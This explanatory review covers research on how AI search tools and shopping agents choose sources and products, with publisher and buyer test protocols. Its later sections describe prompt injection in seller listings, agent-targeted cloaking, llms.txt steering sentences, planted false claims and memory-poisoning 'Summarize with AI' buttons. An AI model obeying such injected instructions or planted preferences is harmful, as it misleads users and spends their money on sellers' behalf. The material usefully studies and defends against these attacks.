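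Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *SAGEO Arena*, put retrieval back into the experiment. They built a search engine over 171,003 web documents, rewrote a document that had reached the answer stage, returned it to the collection and ran the same query again. According to Martinez, rewriting only the body text cut pages' presence in the top 20 retrieved results by about 9%, in the top 10 after a second ranking step by 16%, and final citations by 6%. The design somewhat exaggerates the first two losses, because every page chosen was already near the top and could only stay there or drop out. Rewriting titles, descriptions and headings as well reduced the losses.

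Edits that fix a particular page's weakness have done better than general recipes. *Diagnosing and Repairing Citation Failures in Generative Engine Optimization* (2026) describes AgentGEO, a system that looks for the reason a page was not cited and fixes that problem. On 50 pages, the citation rate rose from 69.98% to 84.29%. In a separate test, pages repaired with one model's feedback also gained about seven points on each of two other models. The high starting rate shows that the setting was favourable, since pages on the open web compete with far more sources.

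*Scoring Without the Engine* (Bajemon and Rochet, 2026) is the closest retest of the 2023 result. Bajemon and Rochet work for a company with a product in this field. They again gave models five sources, but used ten newer model families and compared each edit with neutral filler of the same length. The filler comparison matters because a page might gain simply by getting longer. The table gives their results next to the original ones, both in percentage points of the answer.

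| Edit | Gain in 2023 | Change in 2026 (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Quotations | +7.9 | −0.33 (−0.84 to +0.17) |
| Statistics | +5.9 | −0.28 (−0.97 to +0.43) |
| Cited sources | +5.3 | −0.79 (−1.53 to −0.14) |

The intervals rule out anything close to the original gains. In an early batch of 41 queries, quotations appeared to help by 2.7 points, but by 100 queries the estimate had fallen to 0.5. A company that stopped after the first batch could have reported the larger gain as a success.

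In *What Drives AI Citations?*, Chen and Koudas (2026) collected 468,037 citations over 90 days from commercial tools' answers about US home internet and specialist business software. They mainly compared pages within the same website, because a well-known site may be cited for reasons unrelated to its pages' wording. In the home internet data, a page whose best paragraph matched users' questions one standard deviation more closely had 15.5% more citations. For the title, the figure was 14.1%, though that came from Gemini and Perplexity, not ChatGPT.

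They also sent the home internet questions to ChatGPT's programming interface, which lists the pages each search returns. All 22,315 addresses ChatGPT cited came from its own searches. It consulted an average of 26 pages per question and cited three. It cited 43.8% of the pages it ranked first but only 3.5% of those it ranked 11th to 20th. Within websites, how often ChatGPT retrieved a page and how high it ranked the page explained 32% of the variation in citations, while everything they measured about the page's content explained 2.8%.

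Publishers can't tailor a page very precisely to the searches an AI system runs. *Understanding ChatGPT Citations* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) recorded the searches ChatGPT's website ran when asked 80 questions, 20 times each. In the runs that could be observed, the GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.5 Instant versions never searched for the user's exact words. More than 40% of the candidate pages for a question turned up in only one of its 20 runs. For Chinese questions, about two thirds of the runs searched only in English, which could exclude a Chinese page however well it was written.

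In the newest of these experiments, *Do GEO Gains Survive the Live Web?*, Kong, Wang and colleagues (2026) invented 80 brands and published six live versions of each brand's product page, the original and five rewrites, each made by a different method. They asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok to rank the six. On all three, every rewriting method had a better average rank than the original. Claude, which received the text directly, ranked the original higher than the rewrites. CORE, the most successful method, repeatedly revises a page based on its rankings. Its pages came first for 66% to 76% of the brands on the three live tools. CORE was tuned partly on ChatGPT's rankings, so its ChatGPT result is not an independent test.

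This live test showed which pages the tools chose, but hardly tested whether they could find them, because the main runs gave each tool the six addresses. The products also had identical specifications and nearly identical prices, so the pages differed in little except their wording. The task was closer to choosing between similar shop listings than to searching for the best source on a question.

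### Why the results conflict

Much of the disagreement arises because experiments cover different stages of the search. Tests that supply the sources can show whether wording affects which ones a model cites, and Kong and colleagues' results suggest that it often does. On the open web, rewording a page also changes the words that the search engine matches. A simulated engine may not reproduce this effect accurately. Kim and colleagues' simulation first retrieves pages by matching words, whereas Chen and Koudas found that ChatGPT's ranking depends more on meaning than on shared words.

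The choice of measure explains less of the difference in results than Puerto and colleagues suggest. They argue that the 2023 experiment found gains because it counted words, and a longer mention doesn't necessarily come earlier in the answer. But the 2023 gain from quotations was almost as large after adjusting for position (27.2%) as before (27.8%). Bajemon and Rochet also used a position-adjusted share and found no gain.

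Newer models are a more likely explanation, but this is unproven. Bajemon and Rochet changed the models, the editing method and the control together, so their result cannot show which change removed the gain. Models available at the same time also differ. Pairs of live tools in Kong and colleagues' study agreed on the best product page for only 48.8% to 66.3% of brands.

A page's position in the list of sources can hide the effect of an edit or be mistaken for it. In one of Chen and Koudas' controlled tests, the model behind ChatGPT cited the same source in 60% of answers when it came first and 43% when it came last. Gemini's model cited it about equally often in every position. If an edited page also moves up the list, a ChatGPT test that ignores position will make the new wording look more effective than it is.

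When Aggarwal and colleagues added sources to all five pages at once, the page ranked fifth on Google gained 115.1% in visibility and the page ranked first lost 30.3%. They saw this as good news for small publishers. The result also means that an early adopter's gain doesn't reliably predict what pages will gain once the edit becomes common.

### Which advice survives testing

| Advice | Evidence | Standing |
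|---|---|---|
| Answer the user's question directly, in its own terms | Wan and colleagues' edits; Chen and Koudas' comparisons within websites | Best supported |
| State prices and dates where the question calls for them | A 252,000-trial experiment that Martinez reviews | Moderate support, with sources supplied |
| Find and repair a specific weakness in a page | AgentGEO | Promising, with sources supplied |
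| Add quotations, statistics or references to win citations | Gains in 2023, almost none in two larger retests | Not reproduced |
| Add FAQ blocks, summary boxes or author boxes | Higher citations between websites, but not within them | Correlation only |
| Repeat keywords | Lower share of the answer in 2023 | Avoid |

The correlation between FAQ blocks and citations is misleading. Across all the websites in Chen and Koudas' home internet data, pages with an FAQ block had 18.1% more citations than pages without one. Within the same website, they had 3.4% fewer, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. The most-cited quarter of websites had FAQ blocks on 43% of their pages and the least-cited quarter on 23%, so the first result reflected the websites' other advantages rather than the effect of the block. Structured data followed the same pattern. Any vendor who compares cited with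 uncited pages across the web risks the same mistake.

Statistics and quotations still belong on a page when they are true and help the reader. Adding them just to influence a model is risky. Kong and colleagues' statistics method allowed made-up figures, and an automated checker flagged all 80 descriptions the method produced for numbers that the product specifications did not support.

For a little-known business, coverage elsewhere may matter more than the wording of its own pages. In Chen and Koudas' business software data, the odds that ChatGPT named a vendor were about 40 times higher when the answer cited a third-party page that named it. This is a correlation, and good vendors are probably more likely both to be named by ChatGPT and to appear on the pages it cites. Well-known brands depend less on such pages. In the home internet data, 46% of ChatGPT's mentions of brands that the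 user had not named had no cited page to support them.

### A fair test for a publisher

A before-and-after comparison is not enough to show that optimising a page worked. Martinez describes a website where visits from ChatGPT rose 5.7-fold on the pages its owners had optimised. Visits to the untreated pages also rose 3.5-fold over the same period, because more people were using ChatGPT. A fuller analysis estimated that the changes had multiplied visits by 1.82, but a check using a false start date suggested that chance could still explain this effect.

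One run per question is not enough either. Sielinski (2026), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility*, sampled three AI search tools repeatedly and concluded that single runs look far more precise than they are. If a tool cites a page in two of eight runs, the 95% interval for the true rate is 3% to 65%. Eight runs of one question are therefore not enough on their own, and the test needs many questions.

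1. Choose 20 pages on different topics, so that they don't compete with one another. Write one real user question for each page, in three different phrasings, along with the correct answer.
2. Pick ten of the pages at random to edit, and leave the other ten unchanged. If the edit makes pages much longer, add neutral text of similar length to a third group.
3. Before editing, ask every phrasing eight times in each of three products, spread over several days. This makes 1,440 answers. A smaller test is still useful, but can detect only large effects.
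4. Record the product, model version and date, whether the tool searched, which pages it cited and what it answered. Keep answers with no search or no citation in the total, because leaving them out inflates the citation rate.
5. Edit the ten pages, check that the products are receiving the new text, and repeat step 3.
6. Subtract the change in the control group from the change in the edited group. If citations rise from 20% to 32% on edited pages and from 20% to 28% on the others, the estimated effect is 4 points, not 12. Calculate the uncertainty across pages, since repeated runs of one question are not independent.
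7. Have someone who doesn't know which pages changed compare the answers with the correct facts. If an edit brings more citations but also more wrong prices, undo it.
8. Report each product separately, and repeat the test after a major model update.

Running these questions through a programming interface is cheaper than using the products by hand, but it can't fully replace doing so. In Jiang and colleagues' study, Google Search and OpenAI's interface together returned only 28.3% of the addresses that ChatGPT's website cited with GPT-5.3, and 26.2% with GPT-5.5. A publisher who uses the interface should check at least some of the questions in the product that readers use.

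The accuracy check is needed because an AI answer can cite a page and still misreport it. In a 2023 audit that Martinez also reviews, only 74.5% of citations from four AI search tools supported the statement they were attached to. Shortening "£52 a year, plus £40 for a second bin" to "from £40" might win more citations, but it would give more households the wrong price.

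## Writing and testing product listings for shopping agents

A shopping agent usually has to pick one product, and may also pay for it, whereas an AI search tool can cite several pages in one answer. The agent often picks directly from a page of search results or a list of product data. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) studied these choices in a simulated shop called ACES. They found that agents mostly respond to price and ratings as a buyer would want, but that a product's position on the page can matter as much as either.

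### The facts that an agent compares

A later poster by the same team, Besbes and colleagues, shows two toothpaste listings as an agent received them. The values come from a test, not a live shop.

| Fact | Boka | Colgate | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Title | Fluoride-free, for sensitive teeth | Optic White, for whitening | Seller |
| Price | $35.97 | $12.96 | Seller |
| Average rating | 4.5 | 4.7 | Buyers |
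| Number of reviews | 44,311 | 47,933 | Buyers |
| "Sponsored" badge | Yes | No | Seller buys the ad, shop adds the label |
| "Overall Pick" badge | No | Yes | Shop |
| Low-stock warning | No | No | Shop |

The seller directly controls only the title and the price, so the title has to include everything else a user might ask for, such as brand, colour and size. The agents in ACES were good at matching such requests when the listing included the relevant details. When asked for a product within a budget, in pink or from a named brand, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash never chose a wrong one. Claude Sonnet 4 failed only on colour, in 3.8% of runs.

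Sellers can easily leave out the number of items in a pack. Suppose one seller offers three tubes of toothpaste for £12 and another offers one tube for £5. The pack is cheaper per tube, but if its title doesn't mention the three tubes, an agent comparing prices will mistake the single tube for the better deal. The pack's seller loses a sale and the user pays more per tube, although both prices are correct.

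### A mock shop with eight products

ACES shows the agent a page with eight products in two rows of four. Allouah and colleagues used real Amazon listings from eight categories, including staplers, toothpaste and washing machines. The agent received a screenshot and a request to choose a good product for a typical person. It had to explain its reasoning and then put one product in the basket.

They created 500 versions of the page for each category, shuffling the products and randomly changing their prices, ratings and review counts. In each version, one to four products got a "Sponsored" badge. One of the others got "Overall Pick", the shop's own endorsement, and another got a warning that only a few were left. Because the badges were assigned at random, they carried no information about quality, and any change in the agent's choices had to come from the badge itself.

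The main results cover Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Newer models have since replaced all three, so the figures describe the shopping agents of 2025. The test also covers only the choice itself. In slides about the study, Allouah and colleagues say that the agent did not read reviews, look at further pages or know anything about the user's tastes. They also left out reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, because shoppers would find them slow.

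### The choice model

To separate the influences on each choice, Allouah and colleagues fitted a conditional logit model. Economists use this model to estimate how each feature of an option changes the chance that a buyer picks it. It gives every product on the page a score:

    score = position + badges
            + a × ln(price) + b × rating + c × ln(reviews)
            + product

The agent's chance of picking a product is e^score for that product, divided by the sum of e^score for all eight.

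| Term | Meaning | Estimate for GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Row and column, compared with the bottom row and the fourth column | Top row 1.045; column 1, 1.122; column 2, 0.019; column 3, −0.013 |
| Badges | A fixed amount for each label that the product carries | Sponsored −0.248; Overall Pick 0.802; low stock −0.105 |
| ln(price) | Natural logarithm of the price, so that a 10% cut counts the same for a stapler and a washing machine | a = −1.612 |
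| Rating | Average number of stars | b = 8.300 |
| ln(reviews) | Natural logarithm of the number of reviews, so that each doubling counts the same | c = 0.739 |
| Product | A constant for everything else about the item, such as its brand and picture | One for each product |

The full model also adds a random amount to each score, because an agent does not always make the same choice from the same page. This amount follows a Type I extreme value distribution, which gives the chances their simple formula.

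If all eight products are identical, every term except position is the same for all of them and cancels out. The top-left product scores 1.045 + 1.122 = 2.167, and e^2.167 is about 8.73. The product in the bottom row and third column scores −0.013, and e^−0.013 is about 0.99. The eight exponentials add up to 23.36, so the top-left product has a 37.4% chance of being chosen and the bottom-row product has a 4.2% chance. With no position effect, each product would have a 12.5% chance.

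| GPT-4.1, identical products | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top row | 37.4% | 12.4% | 12.0% | 12.2% |
| Bottom row | 13.1% | 4.4% | 4.2% | 4.3% |

The same calculation gives different best positions for the other models. Claude Sonnet 4 would pick the product in the second column of the top row 27% of the time, and the bottom-left one 3%. Position affected Gemini 2.5 Flash less, with selection rates ranging from 20% for the third column of the top row to 6% for the second column of the bottom row. No single position is best for every agent, although all three favoured the top row.

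The model can also convert an advantage into the price increase that would cancel it out. With GPT-4.1, a seller whose product moved from the bottom row to the top could charge 91% more without lowering its chance of a sale. A rating 0.1 stars higher was worth a 67% price increase, and twice as many reviews were worth 37%. These figures are better for comparing advantages than for setting prices, because a 91% increase is at the edge of what the experiment covered. About 95% of its random price changes were between a 44% cut and an 80% increase.

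Two simplifications also limit the estimates. The model averages each effect over all eight categories, and it assumes that the ratio between two products' chances of being chosen stays the same whatever else is on the page. That assumption may fail when a near-copy of one of the products appears.

### Missed bargains

In a separate test, Allouah and colleagues made all eight products identical except that one was slightly cheaper or had a slightly higher rating. An agent that chose at random would miss the better product 87.5% of the time. The table shows how often each model missed it.

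| Model | 1% cheaper | 10% cheaper | Rating 0.1 higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 63.7% | 32.5% | 57.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 21.0% | 1.2% | 6.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.5% | 0.0% | 28.7% |
| GPT-4o | 25.8% | 6.8% | 71.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9.3% | 1.2% | 15.1% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 2.8% | 1.2% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Newer models generally did better, but Claude Sonnet 4, which almost never missed a lower price, missed the higher rating four times as often as Claude Sonnet 3.7. A buyer can't assume that an upgrade improves every part of an agent's judgement.

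An agent that misses a 1% discount on a $30 lamp costs the user 30 cents. The missed discount matters more to the seller, who may cut a price slightly and gain nothing. The agents' explanations are more worrying than the sums. Some treated all eight listings as identical. Others noticed the lower price but dismissed it as a display error or a temporary discount, or chose what they called the standard price. Nothing on these pages supported suspicion of the lower price, though such suspicion can be sensible in a real shop, where an unusually cheap item may be a fake.

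### Sponsored and endorsed products

Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash were all less likely to pick a product with a "Sponsored" badge. The badge lowered a 10% chance of being picked to 8.9%, 8.0% and 7.9% respectively. "Overall Pick" had a much larger effect, raising the same 10% chance to 24.3%, 19.9% and 42.6%. The low-stock warning had no clear effect on Claude Sonnet 4 or GPT-4.1, and made Gemini 2.5 Flash slightly less likely to pick the product.

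Advertising can still be worth the money despite the penalty. The penalty applies when two products are in the same place, but a seller usually buys an ad to get a better place. With GPT-4.1, moving to the top row adds 1.045 to the score and the badge subtracts 0.248. An ad that moved a product from the bottom row to the top would therefore raise its chance from 10% to about 20%, even with the badge. This applies to ads that a seller buys from the shop, not to sponsorship that pays the agent's operator.

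The agents' response to the "Overall Pick" badge is harder to judge. In a real shop the badge may reflect sales, returns or price, which would give an agent some reason to trust it. In ACES it meant nothing, but the agents could not know that. The size of the effect still shows how much a shop could gain by giving the badge to whichever product makes the shop the most money.

### Model updates, data lists and instructions

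Agents based on different models can produce quite different market shares for the same eight products. Over 1,000 runs with unaltered listings, Claude Sonnet 4 chose one Fitbit watch 45% of the time, while GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each chose it about 25%. Some staplers never sold.

Updating a model can shift sales in the same way. When Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the final release during the study, Allouah and colleagues repeated part of the experiment. The most popular office lamp and toilet paper had both changed, and a Kenmore washing machine's market share had fallen by 25.6 percentage points although its listing had not changed. The release also favoured products in the top row, whereas the preview had slightly favoured those in the bottom row.

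A model's behaviour can also change while its name stays the same. Between August and September 2025, the top-row estimate for Gemini 2.5 Flash rose from 0.344 to 0.659, far more than the margin of error. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 stayed about the same.

Position still affected the agents' choices when Allouah and colleagues gave them the same eight products as a ranked list of plain data, with no page layout or images. By the same calculation as before, GPT-4.1 would pick the first of eight identical products 27% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4 would pick the first 30% of the time and the last 4% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured the third, but that estimate comes from a fifth as many runs.

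Badges mattered even more in the list. "Overall Pick" raised a product from 10% to between 56% and 73%, depending on the model. "Sponsored" cut it to 1.8% with GPT-4.1. This may be because a badge on a page is a small label among pictures and prices, while in the list it is a field like any other. A shop that sends agents a product feed should therefore choose its labels carefully.

Telling the agent to ignore position helped only a little. On the web page, the estimated effect of being in the top row fell from 1.076 to 0.977 for GPT-4.1 and from 1.250 to 1.039 for Claude Sonnet 4. Adding that the user was price-sensitive had a larger effect. A 10% price cut then multiplied the odds that GPT-4.1 would pick a product by 2.65, compared with 1.18 before, and the effect of "Overall Pick" almost vanished. The estimated effect of the top row was still 0.616. Users can thus reduce the influence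 of a shop's badges by telling the agent what matters to them, but part of the layout's influence remains.

### Rewritten descriptions

Sellers can also use AI to rewrite their listings. Allouah and colleagues recorded an agent's choices over 200 runs, picked one product at random, and had GPT-4.1 rewrite its title to appeal more to the agent. They gave GPT-4.1 the product's features and every competitor's sales, and told it not to invent features. They then repeated the 200 runs with the new title, keeping the order of products on each page the same so that only the wording differed.

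The average gain in market share was 2.7 percentage points with Claude Sonnet 4, 4.8 with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.6 with GPT-4.1. The gain was statistically significant on its own in six of the 24 combinations of category and model, where it ranged from 9.0 to 23.6 points. The other 18 combinations may include smaller real gains that the test could not detect. If a product starts with a 20% share, comparing 200 runs before an edit and 200 after will usually miss a change of less than about 8 points.

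A gain with one agent did not carry over to the others. One mousepad gained 21.8 points from its new title with GPT-4.1, but about 5 with Claude Sonnet 4 and 2 with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Real sellers would also rarely have every competitor's sales figures. As with edits for AI search, sellers cannot all gain if they all rewrite their titles.

The results fit those of Kong and colleagues, who found that rewriting a product page improved its ranking when the competing products were nearly the same. Neither experiment shows that the buyer got a better product. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) makes the broader point that a model's choice of a product in a shopping test does not measure what the product is worth to a person.

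### A market with dishonest sellers

Unlike ACES, where every seller told the truth, some sellers lie in Magentic Marketplace, a simulated market that Microsoft announced in November 2025. Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) describe the market in a paper of the same name. A customer's agent searches for restaurants or building contractors, exchanges messages with the sellers' agents, receives offers and pays for one.

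The market measures success in money. Each customer wants certain items and amenities, and values the complete order at twice its average price. If an order costs $11 on average, a customer who gets everything for $10 gains $12. If the restaurant lacks the outdoor seating the customer wants, the order counts as worthless and the customer loses the $10. An agent that pays before checking the amenities can therefore do worse than one that buys nothing.

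To test manipulation, Bansal and colleagues gave restaurants one of six descriptions. One was an ordinary description for comparison, and the others used fake awards, invented customer reviews, scare stories about competitors, or one of two injected instructions. The milder injection told agents to choose the restaurant, and the stronger one posed as an emergency warning against its rivals. The researchers report vulnerabilities across the models. An agent that refuses every injected instruction may still believe a fake award, which it can catch only by checking with whoever gives the award.

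Agents also had problems when businesses were honest. Customers' agents running GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came very close to the best possible result when they were given the three best matches. But when agents had to search for themselves, customers' total gains fell as the number of search results rose from three to 100. The drop was 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on its minimal reasoning setting, and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, however many were available.

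The agents also tended to accept the first offer they received. Bansal and colleagues estimate that this gave fast replies a 10- to 30-fold advantage over better offers. This resembles the top row's advantage in ACES, but depends on timing rather than position. It may also help explain why longer lists made results worse, since an agent that contacts more unsuitable sellers is more likely to get a poor offer first. An operator could counter this bias by having the agent collect offers until a deadline and then compare them together.

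### Tests from 2026

The newest version of the ACES paper keeps the main conclusions. In its abstract, Allouah and colleagues report that agents often concentrate on a few products and ignore others entirely, and that these preferences are unstable. In the later poster, which names Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview, Besbes and colleagues again report position effects that differ between models, a penalty for sponsored products and a large gain from the shop's endorsement. They also report again that models prefer cheaper, better-rated and more widely reviewed products.

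Wadi and Ma (2026), in *Does Rank Still Matter?*, give more reason to think that the 2025 figures are too high for some current agents. They ran 7,000 shopping sessions with five models at different levels of reasoning effort (roughly, how much a model works through before it answers) and compared the results with data on human shoppers. The agents looked at more products than people did, and their likelihood of opening a listing fell less with its distance down the page. Agents were least likely to open listings in the middle, a pattern that people did not show.

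A product's position affected the final choice mainly at low reasoning effort. Higher effort also reduced the disadvantage of middle positions for every model that showed one. This fits with ACES, which tested only models without reasoning. Position may therefore affect two agents built on the same model differently if one operator has chosen a faster and cheaper setting.

*Source Preference in the Wild* (2026) examines whether agents that search the web for themselves pass over a provider whose product meets the user's request because they prefer other sources. It also reviews evidence that agents choosing between tools with the same function favour particular providers and particular positions in the list. If agents do favour certain sources, a small seller could lose a sale for a reason that no change to the listing would fix.

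*A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) describes a direct way to measure how much a seller's persuasion costs the buyer. The method is to put a persuasive cue on one of two products and vary the price until the agent is equally likely to choose either. The price difference at that point is how much of its user's money the agent will spend on the cue. This gives a separate figure for each cue and each pair of products, whereas the ACES estimates come from a formula fitted to all the products at once.

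### Auditing an agent's choices

A buyer can run the following audit by pasting a list of products into an agent, and an operator can run it on a mock page. The basic version takes 240 runs, so a script helps. A pasted list will show whether position matters, but the agent may favour a different position on a real page.

1. Choose eight listings for something that users really buy, and copy the title, price, rating, number of reviews and badges of each. Write the request as a user would. Make sure that the agent cannot complete a purchase.
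2. Shuffle the eight products, then move the last one to the front seven times. This gives eight orders in which every product appears once in every place. Run each order in a new session. Do this ten times with a new shuffle each time, for 80 runs in all.
3. Count how often the agent chose each place. With no position effect, each should get about 10 of the 80 choices, and the chance that any of them gets 19 or more is only about 3%. An agent with GPT-4.1's 2025 preferences would choose the top-left place about 30 times if the products were identical.
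4. Remove all the badges and repeat the 80 runs. If the agent's favourite product changes clearly, find out how the shop awards its badges before relying on the agent. Eighty runs will reveal an effect as large as that of "Overall Pick", but not one as small as that of "Sponsored".
5. Add one option that is plainly best. Copy the agent's favourite listing, lower the price by 10%, and put the copy in place of the least popular product. Leave the badges off, and repeat the 80 runs. The agent has no good reason to choose the dearer of the two, so count every time it does. Even if it never does, the true rate could still be as high as 3.7%.
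6. Work out what the mistakes cost. If the agent misses a £3 saving in one run out of ten, the average loss is 30p per purchase, which a user may accept in return for the time saved. The same rate on washing machines could justify asking the user to approve each purchase.
7. If the results are poor, state the user's priorities in the request or raise the reasoning effort, and run the audit again. Change one thing at a time, so that it is clear which of them helped.
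8. Record the model version, reasoning setting, page representation and date. Repeat the audit whenever one of the first three changes, and every few months even if none has, since Gemini 2.5 Flash's preference for the top row grew within two months under the same name.

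## Telling fair optimisation from manipulation

A seller who states a price in plain text and one who hides an instruction to recommend the product may both want the same sale. Google and Microsoft publish rules on which methods they accept, and a site that breaks them can lose its place in search results and AI answers. Both companies based these rules on older ones for search engines, so the rules fit agents imperfectly.

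### What Google and Bing prohibit

Google defines spam as techniques that deceive users or manipulate its search systems into featuring content prominently. Since May 2026 the definition has explicitly included attempts to manipulate the AI answers in Google Search. According to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google: Spam Policies Apply To AI Responses* (2026), Google made the change to clarify that its spam policies cover all of Search.

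Google does not allow publishers to hide text from visitors solely to manipulate search engines, for example by making it white on a white background. It does allow text that sits behind a tab, appears in a tooltip or helps people who use screen readers. The council could therefore put its holiday collection dates in a panel that opens with a click, but it could not hide a paragraph that repeats "cheapest bin collection".

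Cloaking means showing people and search engines different content to manipulate rankings and mislead users. A paywalled article is not cloaking if Google can see everything a subscriber sees. In its guide to AI search, Google says that making a separate page for every variation of a question, mainly to influence AI answers, breaks its rule against mass-produced content.

Microsoft added its first rule on prompt injection to the Bing guidelines in 2024. Search Engine Roundtable's *Prompt Injection Added To Bing Webmaster Guidelines* (2024) reports that the rule prohibited publishers from attempting such attacks on Bing's language models, and that violators could be demoted or delisted. Microsoft rewrote the guidelines in February 2026. According to Search Engine Journal, they now have a full section on prompt injection and AI manipulation, and the keyword-stuffing rule also covers language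 designed to trigger citations or AI responses.

The same guidelines mention generative engine optimisation and advise publishers to state facts directly and put essential information near the top. A council that moves its charges to the top of the page is following this advice, even if it does so to be cited. Wanting a citation therefore does not by itself make an edit manipulative.

The rules are less clear about Markdown copies for agents. PPC Land (2026) presents replies by Google's John Mueller and Microsoft's Fabrice Canel as a warning that such copies break search policies, but the quoted replies are milder. Mueller asked why a model would want a page that no user sees. Canel said that Bing would crawl both versions anyway to check that they were similar, and that versions people don't see are often neglected or broken. A faithful copy does not meet Google's written definition of cloaking,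 because it misleads nobody. A copy that has drifted from the original is riskier, because a search engine can compare the two texts but can't tell whether the difference was meant to mislead.

These rules apply only to Google's and Microsoft's products, so they do little to protect a user whose agent comes from another company and opens the page directly.

### Three questions for a reviewer

Someone reviewing a page before publication can reduce the rules to three questions.

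**Is the claim true?** The reviewer needs evidence from outside the page to check this. A claim such as "the best service in the county" can't be checked this way, so the page should at least make clear whose opinion it is.

**Do people and agents get the same substance?** The format can differ. The prices, conditions and advertising labels should not.

**Does the text inform the agent or command it?** One way to check is to rewrite the sentence as a statement about the product or page. Any part that can't be rewritten this way is probably a command. Chen, Chen and Karray (2026), in *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web*, found two documentation sites that used their Markdown pages to tell agents that the page overrides what they remember from training. The software may have changed after the model was trained, which is useful for an agent to know, but the sites could have given the version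 number and date and left the agent to draw the conclusion.

A page has to pass all three tests, and real cases fail different ones:

| Case | Is it true? | Same substance for people and agents? | Informs or commands? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented contest on a public page | No | Yes | Informs |
| "Summarize with AI" button that also plants a preference | Varies | No | Commands |
| Sponsored page that only AI agents receive | Varies | No | Informs |
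| Public llms.txt file that tells models what to recommend | Varies | Yes | Commands |
| Faithful Markdown copy | Yes | Yes | Informs |

A command can do harm even when it is published openly. Chen and colleagues took 66 steering sentences from real llms.txt files and asked open models questions about the sites, with each sentence either kept or removed. Answers followed the sentence 6.9 percentage points more often when it was kept. When the models had been told to treat retrieved text as untrusted, the increase was still 6.7 points.

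### False claims in plain view

In February 2026 Thomas Germain, a technology reporter at the BBC, published a page on his own website that ranked technology journalists by their skill at eating hot dogs. He cited an invented contest in South Dakota and put himself first. He says in Scientific American's interview *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory* that ChatGPT and Google were repeating the ranking as fact within 24 hours. He also made up several traffic police officers famous for hula-hooping. When the host searched Google for them during the interview, its AI answer named and described two of them.

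This was a demonstration, and Germain gives no figure for how often the tools repeated his claims. He also reports more serious cases. In one, AI answers about a medical product drew on a fake study that a company had put online.

Germain's page fails only the first of the three questions, because its information was false. People and agents received the same text, which contained no instructions for the agents. The models correctly treated it as information.

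Defences against injection therefore don't help. A filter for commands would detect nothing, and a model that perfectly separated instructions from data would still repeat the ranking, just as a database protected against SQL injection will still store a false address. Blocking risky tools doesn't help either, because the harm is in the answer.

A harder case is a company that publishes a list of the best products in its field and puts its own first. Germain cites a study in which ChatGPT used such a list for about 44% of questions about the best product of some kind. The company may sincerely believe its ranking, and a person reading it on the company's site can allow for the bias. They can't do so when an AI answer repeats the ranking without saying who wrote it. A fair list would state at the top that the company makes one of the products, and give the criteria and results so that others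 can check them. The agent's operator can also help by making sure that answers name the source.

### Thin topics, repeated claims and old pages

Hot-dog eating among journalists was an easy subject to take over. Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* notes that Google's search data for the topic is a flat line. Search companies call a topic with few reliable pages a data void. Microsoft's *How Bing delivers search results* (2025) lists exploiting a data void among the manipulations that may lead the company to adjust Bing's ranking. Bing also weighs a site's reputation, but that helps only if a more reputable page covers the same subject.

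Many useful questions fall into data voids, such as whether a new product works with an old one or when a small shop opens. A publisher can fill some of these gaps by stating the facts on its own site, so an agent doesn't have to rely on a third party's page.

Repetition can make a false claim look confirmed. After Germain's story appeared, Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider published a rival page that put her first, but the AI tool still named Germain. He thinks this was mainly because his BBC article and several blog posts had repeated his claim, even though the BBC article said it was false.

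Independent confirmation is much stronger evidence than repetition. Suppose a claim is initially as likely to be true as false, and each of three websites judges such claims correctly 80% of the time. If all three check the claim independently and confirm it, the chance that it is true is over 98%. If only one checks and confirms it and the other two copy that site, the chance is 80%. An agent that counts pages without tracing where they got the claim will be far too confident.

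Some companies now sell this kind of repetition. Search Engine Roundtable reports that an AI software platform began promoting a way to buy brand mentions automatically, and that Google's Gary Illyes warned against buying them to appear in AI answers. Google's guide also says that inauthentic mentions are less helpful than they might seem, because its AI features depend on the systems that block spam, but it gives no measurements for this claim. Buying mentions is tempting because, as Chen and Koudas found, ChatGPT was much more likely to name a software vendor when it cited another site that named that vendor.

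Old pages can cause errors without anyone intending to deceive. If the council leaves last year's charges online at a separate address, an agent may report the old price as current. Microsoft's *Evolving role of the index* explains why this matters more for AI answers than for ordinary search. A person reading search results can notice an old date and try another link, but an AI answer may merge several sources into one sentence. The council should redirect the old page to the new one, or mark it at the top as out of date and link to the current charges.

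Preferring recent pages solves only part of the problem, because a fabricated page can also be new. Microsoft says an AI system should also recognise when sources conflict, and give no answer if the evidence is missing, stale or contradictory. It presents this as a design goal and does not report how often its products meet it.

### Preferences planted in an assistant

Many AI assistants can remember a user's preferences between conversations. In February 2026, Microsoft (2026) reported that companies were trying to add themselves to those memories, a practice it calls AI recommendation poisoning. The companies put "Summarize with AI" buttons on their websites. Users who clicked expected a summary, but the button also sent the assistant an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source or to favour it in later answers.

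Over 60 days, Microsoft found 50 distinct examples from 31 companies in emailed links to AI assistants. All the companies were real businesses, and one sold security products. Several examples concerned health or financial advice. The most aggressive were attempts to store full marketing copy in the assistant's memory.

These figures are for attempts, and Microsoft does not report how many succeeded. It says results varied between assistants and over time. It could no longer reproduce some previously reported behaviour in its own Copilot. The sample came from email traffic, so it does not show what share of websites use such buttons.

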